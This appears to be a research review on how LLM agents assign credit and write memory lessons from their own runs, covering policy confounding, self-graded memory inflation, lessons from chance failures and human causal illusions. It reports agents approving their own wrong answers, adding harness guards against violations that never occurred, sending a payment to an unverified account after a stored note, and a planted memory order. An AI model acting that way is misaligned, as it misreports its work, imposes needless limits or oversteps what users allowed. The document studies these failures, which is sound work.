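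The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the benefit each step adds over every order in which the steps could be added. If two steps earn 50 points together but nothing alone, whichever comes second adds 50 points, so each gets 25. SCAR divides credit among parts of an answer this way, and SHARP uses a similar calculation for teams of agents. An exact calculation for 20 steps needs results for more than a million combinations, so these methods use samples.

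A Shapley value summarizes causal contrasts if researchers run the combinations, but is a proxy if a model is used to estimate their results. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes the first approach. It reruns steps under the agent's own policy and uses Shapley values to handle interactions. Its results were accurate enough to pass validation on artificial systems with known effects.

The kind of evidence a method uses is not always clear. C3, for example, measures credit by replacing one agent's turn. Zhang's survey describes it as generally relying on a model to predict the rest of the run, while Matteson describes it as replaying the run from text.

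### How well researchers have tested these methods

Zhang's survey includes a close reading of 42 of the 56 core papers. Forty compared their method with a matched baseline that gives credit to whole episodes, and 39 tested the effect of the credit component itself. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Ten repeated the training to measure uncertainty, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, but many of the gains they report could partly reflect unequal budgets or a lucky training run.

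Higher scores after training also don't show that a method identified the right steps. Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested this directly in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text. At each of 172 points, the study ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated everything with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

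The two sets of causal contrasts had a correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.33. Just three of the 172 contrasts were clearly different from zero, so even 16 runs per action were too few to rank most steps reliably.

In an earlier comparison with three runs per action, a language-model judge's grades had a small but statistically detectable median rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured contrasts. For hindsight scores adapted from HCAPO, the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Noise in the measured contrasts probably lowered both figures.

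The study also used the hindsight scores to choose where to intervene in 30 failed runs. Trying the most promising alternative at the chosen step raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action there. The advantage over intervening at a random step was only 3.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit may have come from testing several alternatives, whether or not the scores had found the step that caused the failure.

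## Learners that produce their own evidence

Most learners see only the results of the actions they choose, though researchers can restore a saved state and test a different action. A learner that credits a behavior with success tends to repeat it, and then stops seeing what happens without it. If the behavior didn't cause the success, the learner can therefore miss the evidence that would correct its mistake.

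### When the comparison disappears

In the export job, the agent left the cache alone on only five of 25 nights. Its estimate of ΔP therefore has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 20 percentage points. The table shows how the standard error after 100 nights depends on how often the agent clears the cache, assuming the export succeeds 80% of the time whether or not the agent does so.

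| Nights with clearing | Nights without clearing | Standard error of ΔP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 8 points |
| 80 | 20 | 10 points |
| 95 | 5 | 18 points |
| 99 | 1 | 40 points |
| 100 | 0 | No estimate possible |

An agent that clears the cache on 99% of nights would need about 2,500 nights, or nearly seven years, to match the precision that an even split gives in 100. If it clears the cache every night, extra nights don't help, because it only learns more precisely that the export succeeds 80% of the time after clearing and has no nights without clearing to compare.

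The Rescorla-Wagner rule gets stuck in the same way. The mistaken credit for clearing the cache faded when the agent sometimes left the cache alone. If the agent clears it every night, the credit instead rises to about 0.53 and stays there, because there are no nights without clearing to show that the background alone accounts for the successes.

A false belief that something fails can be just as hard to correct, and more harmful. The disk check raises the export's success rate from 65% to 95%, but one agent in 20 will still see the export fail the first time it runs the check. If that agent decides the check is useless and never runs it again, its success rate will stay at 65% and it won't discover the mistake. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) cites a survey that describes this as the central risk for agents that store reflections on their own failures.

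### Policy confounding

A learner can also do the right thing and lose track of why it works. Suppose the agent runs the disk check at 1:30 every night and starts the export at 2:00. The check has always run by 2:00, so the agent can ignore the check's status and go by the time alone. If someone restarts the agent at 1:55 one night, it starts the export on time but without the check, and the chance of success is 65% instead of 95%.

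Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Their definition uses the agent's state representation $\Phi$, which is the part of the available information that the agent relies on. A policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some situation $s$ and action $a$,

$$
R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a)
$$

or if the same mismatch appears in predictions of the next situation. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives at $\Phi(s)$ by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that something sets $\Phi(s)$ from outside, so everything the agent ignores can take any possible value. In the example, $\Phi$ is the time on the clock. At 2:00 the export succeeds 95% of the time if the agent followed its routine, but the rate could be either 95% or 65% if it didn't.

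The researchers demonstrated the effect in gridworlds, which are small simulated maps made of cells. In one, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It earns 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can tell the color from its location instead.

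The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's episodes, could no longer pick the correct goal. Their scores on the icy maze had improved early in training, then fallen once they settled on fixed routes, because they stopped visiting the situations in which the signal mattered. The icy maze was not a new task, since the routes that the ice forced on the agents were all possible in the original maze.

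Keeping older experience protected against this. Agents trained with DQN, a method that also learns from stored past steps, did well on the icy maze when they kept the last 100,000 steps but got worse when they kept only 10,000. Continuing to choose a random action 10% of the time prevented the decline even with the smaller store. However, replacing 20% of actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze but not in a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. The researchers designed these worlds to expose the problem and left open how often it arises in realistic ones.

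In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how quickly the informative cases disappear in a version of the key corridor. The table covers the moments when the agent is next to the door and knows only its location.

| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Share of arrivals without the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without it |
|---|---|---|---|
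| 50% | 16.8% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1.8% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 0.1% or less | +0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, it almost never arrives without the key, so it gets few chances to learn that the key matters. The advantage partly makes up for this because it is large for the rare failures and small for the routine successes. A learner that uses raw returns instead gives every success 1 and every failure 0. In the experiments, agents trained on advantages coped with the altered worlds, but those trained on raw returns did badly.

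This protection disappeared when the software rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, as most versions of PPO do. GRPO, which Suau did not test, also rescales them. A larger update for a rare case also doesn't help if the case never occurs.

Notes written by a language-model agent can also fail outside the agent's usual tasks. In an example from *The Memory Trap*, a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking during a routine clean-up, and the agent notes that it should not ask for confirmation. The note is harmless while the agent only does clean-ups, but the agent later sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

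### People who choose what to test

People rate a useless drug more highly when more patients take it, and outside the laboratory they often decide for themselves how often to use a remedy. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, let 64 psychology students doing the medicine task choose whether to treat each of 40 patients. 75% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The students gave the drug 72% of the time and rated it 54 out of 100 on average.

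Students with stronger paranormal beliefs gave the drug more often (a correlation of 0.39) and rated it more highly (0.28). Differences in how often they gave it fully accounted for the link between their beliefs and their ratings. Beliefs had no detectable relation to ratings of a second drug that did work, raising recovery from 12.5% to 75%, so believers' higher ratings of the first drug did not just reflect a general tendency to give high ratings.

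The students, playing doctors, may have treated most patients to cure them rather than to test the drug. That is sensible if the drug could work and has no downside, but it leaves few untreated patients to learn from.

Later research suggests that choosing one's own evidence only partly explains causal illusions. Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2022), in *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs*, describe a study by Griffiths and colleagues in which people judged whether a switch controlled a light bulb. The researchers told participants to press the switch about half the time, which limited how much they could skew the evidence. Superstitious participants still showed a stronger illusion that the switch controlled the light.

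Torres and colleagues used the same story but let students press as often as they liked. The bulb lit up on 75% of trials whether or not they pressed. Among 100 students, those who pressed more gave higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.41), though some may have pressed more because they already thought the switch worked. Belief in pseudoscience was weakly related to the ratings (0.17) but not to how often students pressed (0.04). In a second experiment, however, believers introduced the possible cause more often and again formed stronger illusions. The researchers conclude that believers may differ from nonbelievers both in the evidence they look for and in how they interpret it.

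The first experiment's analysis left out 11 students who had pressed on every trial or on none, because they could not compare pressing with not pressing. That was reasonable for measuring illusions when pressing has no effect on the outcome, but it removed the people with the most one-sided evidence. With everyone included, the link between pseudoscientific belief and ratings fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

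### The agent that threw its towers

An agent that writes notes can keep a false belief in them, where others can read it. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents 30 hours each on separate copies of a simulated island, with no assigned task. The agents could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. The island and the model's working context reset every hour, but the agents kept their memory files.

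The researchers then gave each agent one-hour tasks and compared it with agents that had no notes. Experience usually helped. When the task was to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents reached only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

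One of these two, Agent 7, had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false. The researchers erased every mention of the belief and ran the edited and original agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Since the notes were the only difference, this is good evidence that the false belief made the agent perform worse, although it comes from a single agent, which the researchers had chosen for its poor results. An agent that follows such a note rarely places blocks, so it has little chance to learn that placing works.

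Another agent escaped a similar trap. It had recorded as fact that a rock on the island could not be placed, but a single later attempt from a greater height proved this wrong. The agent then used the rock to reach the island's highest point.

*Honest Lying* describes an agent that was misled by its own reflections. The agent used an older model, GPT-3.5, and wrote a reflection after every failed attempt at a household task in ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that required any reflection, it mostly repeated itself, and none of its 121 reflections on those tasks mentioned the right object. On a task about putting a cool mug in a coffee machine, it wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although it received the correct instructions at the start of every attempt. When Dixit and colleagues wiped its memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try,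 compared with seven and eight attempts when it kept its reflections. Wiping the memory did not help with the other 14.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* describes a "self-confirmation trap", a loop in which an agent makes an error, endorses it while reflecting, and stores it as advice. To measure how this affects later behavior, the researchers took customer-service tasks for which the agent's memory search returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They ran the tasks 60 times under each of three conditions.

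| The wrong lesson | Agent repeated the error | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent still made the error 30% of the time without the lesson. Agents tend to store mistakes they are already prone to make, so deleting a bad note removes only part of the problem.

### Rewards that agents give themselves

Many agents also grade their own runs, because no answer key is available after deployment. They save each run with its grade and reuse those that seem to have gone well. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of them, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The grading setups differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

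An inflated grade can do further harm each time the agent consults its memory. Suppose the chance of retrieving a memory with grade $Q$ is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where a smaller $T$ means a stronger preference for high grades. With $T = 0.5$, raising a wrong memory's grade from 0 to 1 multiplies its odds of being retrieved by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the agent instead retrieves memories by their similarity to the new task, the grade doesn't affect which ones it retrieves, but a high grade can still lead it to rely on a wrong one.

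Asadolahi and colleagues model the resulting loop. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and let the agent's error rate be $e = e_0 + \kappa p$, where $e_0$ is the rate with a clean memory. If the agent approves a fraction $\ell$ of its failures and $s$ of its successes, the share of wrong runs among those it newly trusts is

$$
\frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}
$$

Suppose an agent with a clean memory fails on 20% of tasks and approves 40% of its failures and 90% of its successes. At first, 10% of the runs it trusts are wrong. Suppose also that $\kappa$ is 0.38, which is about the value estimated for an agent that answers questions by querying databases. The wrong runs kept in memory then raise the error rate to 23.8%, which raises the share of trusted runs that are wrong to 12.2%. As this repeats, the share levels off at about 13% and the error rate at about 25%.

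In this example, the feedback makes matters worse, but the harm does not grow without limit. The effect on the database agent was also smaller than the theory might suggest. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory, so the memory still helped on balance. Lowering the grades of memories that a separate check flagged as probably wrong, without using the correct answers, raised accuracy to 56.9%.

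Regrading the memories with a stronger model helped little because it tended to make the same mistakes. On the factual questions, the correlation between grades and correctness rose from 0.22 to 0.32 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but to 0.81 with a verifier that looked up outside evidence.

### Early luck and task order

Correct grades do not solve the whole problem. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the memory system each benchmark's own pass-or-fail result for each task. They tested two published memory methods with GPT-5-mini on web-browsing tasks in 12 categories, and ran everything three times.

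Results varied more from run to run with memory than without it in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less in five and equally in two. On tasks in GitLab, a website for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points with a method called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variability, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. Such a pattern would arise if early luck determined which lessons an agent stored and those lessons influenced everything it did later.

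When a map website failed to load in time, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent then saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the lesson and used the formula in later tasks.

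The order of the tasks mattered even more. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in their usual order, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the same tasks were shuffled, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The usual order puts tasks that the agent mostly solves before ones that it mostly fails. This may let the agent collect sound lessons first, but users of a deployed agent will not sort their requests this way.

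Ye and colleagues suspected that the memory system had too little information about the tasks. For example, it recommended programming interfaces to an agent that could only use a browser. Giving the memory system scoring criteria, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than it did without memory, and the rest of the loss remains unexplained.

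### Rewriting useful memories

Agents often revise their lessons after every task to keep them short. Each revision starts from the agent's previous summary, so it builds on any mistakes already there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using 19 visual puzzles from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. GPT-5.4 had solved all of them without memory. The model wrote lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles and revised them after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the solutions did not cause the decline.

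The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 tasks. Average accuracy on a single attempt fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point drop measures the damage better than the fall from a perfect score on the 19 puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because the model could solve them.

Newer models show a similar pattern when they manage their own memory.

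| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Because the scores are noisy, some decline from the highest of several is likely by chance. But only Claude Sonnet 5 finished with higher accuracy than it had without memory, so the early benefit did not last for the other three models.

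Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped unrelated tasks together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted their lessons too closely to the few cases they had seen. Keeping the original records of past runs often worked as well as summarizing them. Agents that could choose mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize. The originals preserve exceptions that a summary might lose, but they cannot include runs the agent never tried.

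## Lessons that agents write from their own runs

Agent 7 kept its false belief about placing blocks because it had written the belief down. Such a belief can form as soon as a run ends, when a language model reads the record and writes down why the run succeeded or failed. The model often has no other run for comparison.

### One cycle of a memory-writing agent

Two systems from 2023 established the basic method. Reflexion has the model write a critique after each failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. According to Dixit and colleagues, Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without the critiques. ExpeL compares failed runs with successful ones to derive rules for all tasks. A mistaken rule could therefore affect every task, rather than only one as a mistaken critique does in Reflexion, although Dixit and colleagues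 did not test this.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built on both ideas. Their system repeats the following cycle:

1. It finds the past task most similar to the new one and adds the lessons from that task to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task, first discussing at each step whether to use each lesson.
3. The same language model reads the request, the agent's actions and the result, and labels the run a success or a failure. It does not see the correct answer.
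4. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success, its instructions are to analyze why the run succeeded. After a failure, they are to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that.
5. The system adds the new lessons to its memory without merging or deleting any.

When a lesson recommends a step, such as clearing the cache before an export, the cycle doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds without it.

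The verdict in the third step determines which question the model answers in the fourth. On WebArena's online shopping tasks, 72.7% of the verdicts were right. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates when 70–90% of the verdicts were right. But they flipped the verdicts at random. A real judge may make the same mistake on every run of a certain kind, which could do more harm, as it does in training.

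The lessons helped in the original tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate on 187 shopping tasks was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding the lessons from failures meant about six more tasks solved. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, found a much smaller benefit with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 64.2% of WebArena tasks without memory and 64.4% with ReasoningBank. On a long series of coding tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank eventually did worse than the one without memory. Song and colleagues were testing a competing system of their own, but their version of ReasoningBank could see the official results and answers, an advantage the original lacked.

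An extension of ReasoningBank has the agent attempt each task several times and asks the model how the successful attempts differed from the others. This is closer to a test of cause and effect, since the situation stays the same while the actions vary. With five attempts per task, the best attempt succeeded on 55.1% of tasks, compared with 52.4% when the model wrote lessons from each attempt separately. The attempts still differ in many ways, so the model can pick out the wrong difference.

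### A test of lessons from chance outcomes

An export can fail because the agent chose the wrong tool or because a server was briefly busy. Nakayashiki tested whether a failure caused by a busy server leads the agent to write a lesson that makes it choose a worse tool next time.

The study used 256 artificial scenarios, called worlds. In each one, an agent regularly performs a task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, using either of two tools that cost the same. A log shows the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the agent should keep using it.

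The study used a scripted previous run in which the agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the run either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from this run, using a slightly modified version of ReasoningBank's released instructions. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

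Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often they named the worse tool, averaged over the models.

| Memory item | After a chance failure of the better tool | After a lucky success of the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that run | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the same run with the opposite result | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Order to always use the worse tool | 17.6% | 12.0% |

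After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant fact. They had the same log and knew about the failure in both conditions, so the lesson caused the difference. After subtracting the tiny difference between conditions that appeared when the better tool had succeeded, the effect was 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting these answers, which makes a chance finding less likely.

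The lesson had this effect only together with the reported failure. When the models read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time. One example suggests how the lesson and the failure combine. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool if the first one fails during a run. The next session applied this advice to its first choice in a new run. It abandoned a tool that had succeeded in 309 of 365 logged runs for one that had succeeded in 196 of 365.

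Trying the other tool after an error is reasonable within the same run, so the model that read the lesson applied it too broadly. In other cases the lesson itself could be flawed. The study did not measure how often each happened.

### How the effect varied

In half the worlds, the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, a model might reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken, so only the 4.2 points clearly measure an error. But in the example with 202 and 145 successes, switching would make sense only if there were more than about a 28% chance that the better tool was broken and sure to fail again. That is a high estimate for a tool that the prompt described as operational and whose log had been stable for months. Models given the irrelevant fact almost never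 switched.

Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect. The log may have protected the models, since it plainly showed that the other tool was better. The writing instructions may also matter, because after a failure the models are told to give a way to prevent it, which encourages a change even when none is needed. The study tested neither explanation. The result may also not hold for agents without such a log. The web agent that Ye and colleagues studied kept using its distance formula after it happened to give an acceptable answer.

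The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one when they had read the lesson. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 5.1% of worlds and GPT-6 Luna in 3.1%. The effect was clearest in the other six models. The next table gives their rates after such a failure, including results for two changed writing instructions.

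| Model | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with a note on decision quality | Lesson, one instruction for both outcomes | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 41.4% |
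| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

Kimi K3 never followed the planted order in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times. But both models chose the worse tool in more than 10% of runs after reading lessons they had written themselves. A developer who checked for memory attacks only by planting orders would have missed this problem.

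Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would not have identified the harmful ones either. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures and never switched to it. After one failure, it wrote that the result was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and that the agent should keep using the same tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons but switched to it in 10.5% of runs.

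The note on decision quality told the model to judge the choice by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the choice was unsound. This lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other version replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single one, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%, but the study doesn't show which of these two changes helped. By the study's criterion, the note reduced the harm in three of the six affected models and the single-instruction version did so in five, but neither helped Mistral Large 4.

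All the failures in the study were temporary, so an agent that never updated its choice would have scored perfectly. The results therefore can't show whether the new instructions improve judgment or just discourage change. If a tool had broken permanently, a model allowed to change nothing might have failed to learn about it.

The study covers only one lesson, which the model read once before choosing between two tools. It did not test agents that collect lessons over many runs. The models also had a full log, which real agents often lack. Another useful control would be a memory item that reported the failure without advice, because the lesson may have worked partly by mentioning the failure a second time.

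### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People make a similar error. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) is about outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975) is about hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems more predictable to people who already know it.

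After a chance failure, the lessons the models wrote made them more likely to abandon a sound choice, even though they still had the evidence for it. In this respect, they resemble a person with outcome bias, who might blame an engineer for choosing the better export tool on a night when it failed.

The models' behavior resembles outcome bias less closely after lucky successes. Outcome bias should also make a bad choice look good when it happens to work, but the models' lessons did not lead them to repeat such a choice. Studies of outcome bias also measure how people evaluate a past decision, while Nakayashiki recorded the next choice. Qwen 3.8 Max could recommend a backup tool even if it would not rate the original choice as wrong. To test for outcome bias directly, researchers could ask models to rate the same decision after a success and after a failure.

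The experiment did not test hindsight bias. Testing it would require asking models how likely the failure had been, with and without telling them that it happened. Nakayashiki cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility, in which hindsight affected language models much more than people. Those models were judging a case within one conversation, so the result does not show that hindsight bias shapes the lessons agents store. Nakayashiki did not give the two-tool task to people, so we cannot compare the size of the effect in models and people on that task.

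### Errors in lessons from failures

A failed run contains many steps that could have caused the failure, and the agent must find the one that did. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents do this when they learn only from failures. Each model received tasks it had already failed three times. The agents stored what they learned as ReasoningBank lessons, as a written skill or as changes to the harness. They received no verdicts or correct answers and were not told that every run they learned from had failed.

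The researchers then checked the stored updates by hand and found four types of error. The table gives the range across 11 combinations of model, method and benchmark. One update could contain several errors.

| Error | Example | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a step that contributed to the failure | Treating an exhaustive search that used up the budget as a good strategy | 19.7–43.8% |
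| Misattribution: missing the real cause or naming a wrong one | Taking the filters on the wrong category page as proof of having reached the right category | 24.6–53.2% |
| Losing a condition or adding certainty | Storing a rule to leave every results page, although this is needed only before another search | 19.5–35.1% |
| Giving harmful instructions | Giving up on a repair after three failed explanations, although other repairs remained | 23.0–43.2% |

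Misattribution was most common with ReasoningBank on a customer-service benchmark, where it affected 53.2% of the reviewed updates by Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, made fewer such errors. With the method that changes the harness, its misattribution rates on the three benchmarks were 31.0%, 39.0% and 24.6%, compared with 38.6%, 44.2% and 32.4% for Qwen3.5-27B.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the tasks were unusually hard for each model and the agents had to guess whether they had succeeded. But deployed agents often lack reliable information about whether they succeeded too, and they most need to learn on difficult tasks.

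When the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, the agents recovered slightly more of the tasks the lessons came from. On new tasks, they did no better than agents without lessons in four of five comparisons. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task, so an agent can identify the cause of one failure without learning anything that helps on other tasks.

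Lessons from successful runs led to larger gains on new tasks than lessons from failed runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows a complete procedure that works, while a failure shows only something to avoid. But the successful runs came from tasks that the model solved every time, so the difference could be partly because those tasks were easier. ReasoningBank's original results fit the more limited conclusion that lessons from failures can help an agent that also has lessons from successes.

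### When feedback says too little

The quality of a lesson also depends on the feedback the agent gets from its environment. An agent told only that it failed cannot tell whether it chose the wrong object or the wrong action. Dixit and colleagues' household agent kept writing about a tomato when its task involved a mug. They compared Reflexion's logs across several kinds of task and counted the tasks in which at least half of the later reflections nearly copied an earlier one. This happened in 16 of 50 household tasks and 55 of 67 online shopping tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. It happened in four of 23 programming problems, where tests showed which input had produced the wrong result. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

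A more direct experiment used the 16 household tasks with repetitive reflections. A program listed the failed actions and restated the task, so the model didn't have to find its own mistakes. The right object was named in 134 of 156 reflections, up from none of 121. Part of this increase is unsurprising because the new prompt restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, compared with two when it had no memory.

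A different model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, but it too solved only two tasks. Naming the right object is a weak test of a reflection, because the agent must also identify its mistake and be able to do something better. Both models are old, so these results are mainly useful as examples of how reflection can fail.

### A lesson contaminated by the answer key

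A model can write a worse lesson when it sees the correct answer. In an early version of Hippo, the model that wrote lessons could see the benchmark's answer key. One task asked which repositories with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model wrote a lesson advising the agent to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. That advice is logically sound, but it omits how to find the repositories or check their stars.

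The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although the correct answers were repository names. It failed all eight attempts at each task. In a later version, Song and colleagues hid the answer key from the model and stopped using lucky successes as good examples. The new lesson told the agent to open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the numbers. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. Because the researchers made both changes in the same version, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the key.

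Agents sometimes succeeded by luck. In one WebArena run, the agent looked at a list of projects, stopped before finishing its check and gave no answer. The benchmark accepted the empty response because the expected answer was "N/A". A language-model judge flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted runs (5.2%) as successes for the wrong reasons, and 345 of these contained no answer. Two people reviewed a sample of accepted runs and agreed with the judge on 86 of the 94 flagged runs where they both reached the same clear conclusion.

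Here the official verdict was "success", so a system that relies on such verdicts would prompt the model to explain why giving up early had worked. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with the official verdicts, success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points across the five websites. The drop was largest on the map website, which also had the most cases where the answer was "N/A" or "None". But the judge had also explained ordinary failures, so removing it took away those explanations as well as the warnings about luck.

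### Guards against failures that never happened

A self-improving agent can also respond to a failure by changing its harness, for example by adding a guard that blocks a certain action. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would add such a guard when nothing had gone wrong.

The models read records of a simple board game and chose from four additions to the harness. One addition, a guard against "special-rule violations", worked only against an illegal castling move. The game could not produce this move, so it appeared only when the researchers inserted it. Every other move was labeled legal or illegal, and a program could check any violation a model reported. Five models each made 12 choices for every type of record.

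| Records shown to the models | Runs that added the castling guard |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling moves inserted | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with some repeated squares | 15 of 60 |

The first two rows show that the models could recognize a real violation and leave the harness alone. In the third case, they called the repeated squares likely violations, although each move was labeled "legal" and the game had no rule against repetition. GLM-5.1 made 11 of the 15 additions, and two models made none. The experiment therefore shows that the error can happen but gives little idea of how common it is.

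Further tests found that three conditions had to coincide when the models made a single choice:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. Repeated squares, which matter in some real board games, led to the guard in 13 of 60 runs of a follow-up test. Three other patterns, such as moves along one diagonal, never did in 180 runs.
- The prompt had to leave open whether there were other rules. One sentence saying that the rules were complete reduced the additions from 15 to 0 of 60.
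- The instructions had to assume that something had failed. When the researchers replaced "failing games" with neutral wording, the additions again fell to 0 of 60.

The third condition resembles ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs, which also implies that something about the run needs to change. Neutral wording reduced the error in both cases. The board-game study gives clearer evidence of the effect of implying that a change is needed, because the researchers varied this separately from the other conditions.

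The models also sometimes added the castling guard without that wording when they worked in a loop. In each of four rounds, they could add guards but not remove any, and the loop accepted every addition that did not lower the score. The score was the share of games without a remaining violation, and it was already 100%. The castling guard was present in one of 60 loops after the first round, eight after the second, ten after the third and 11 after the fourth. One model had never added the guard when it made a single choice and every move was legal, but it did so in five of its 12 loops. The job of adding guards seems to have created some of the same pressure as an instruction to fix failures.

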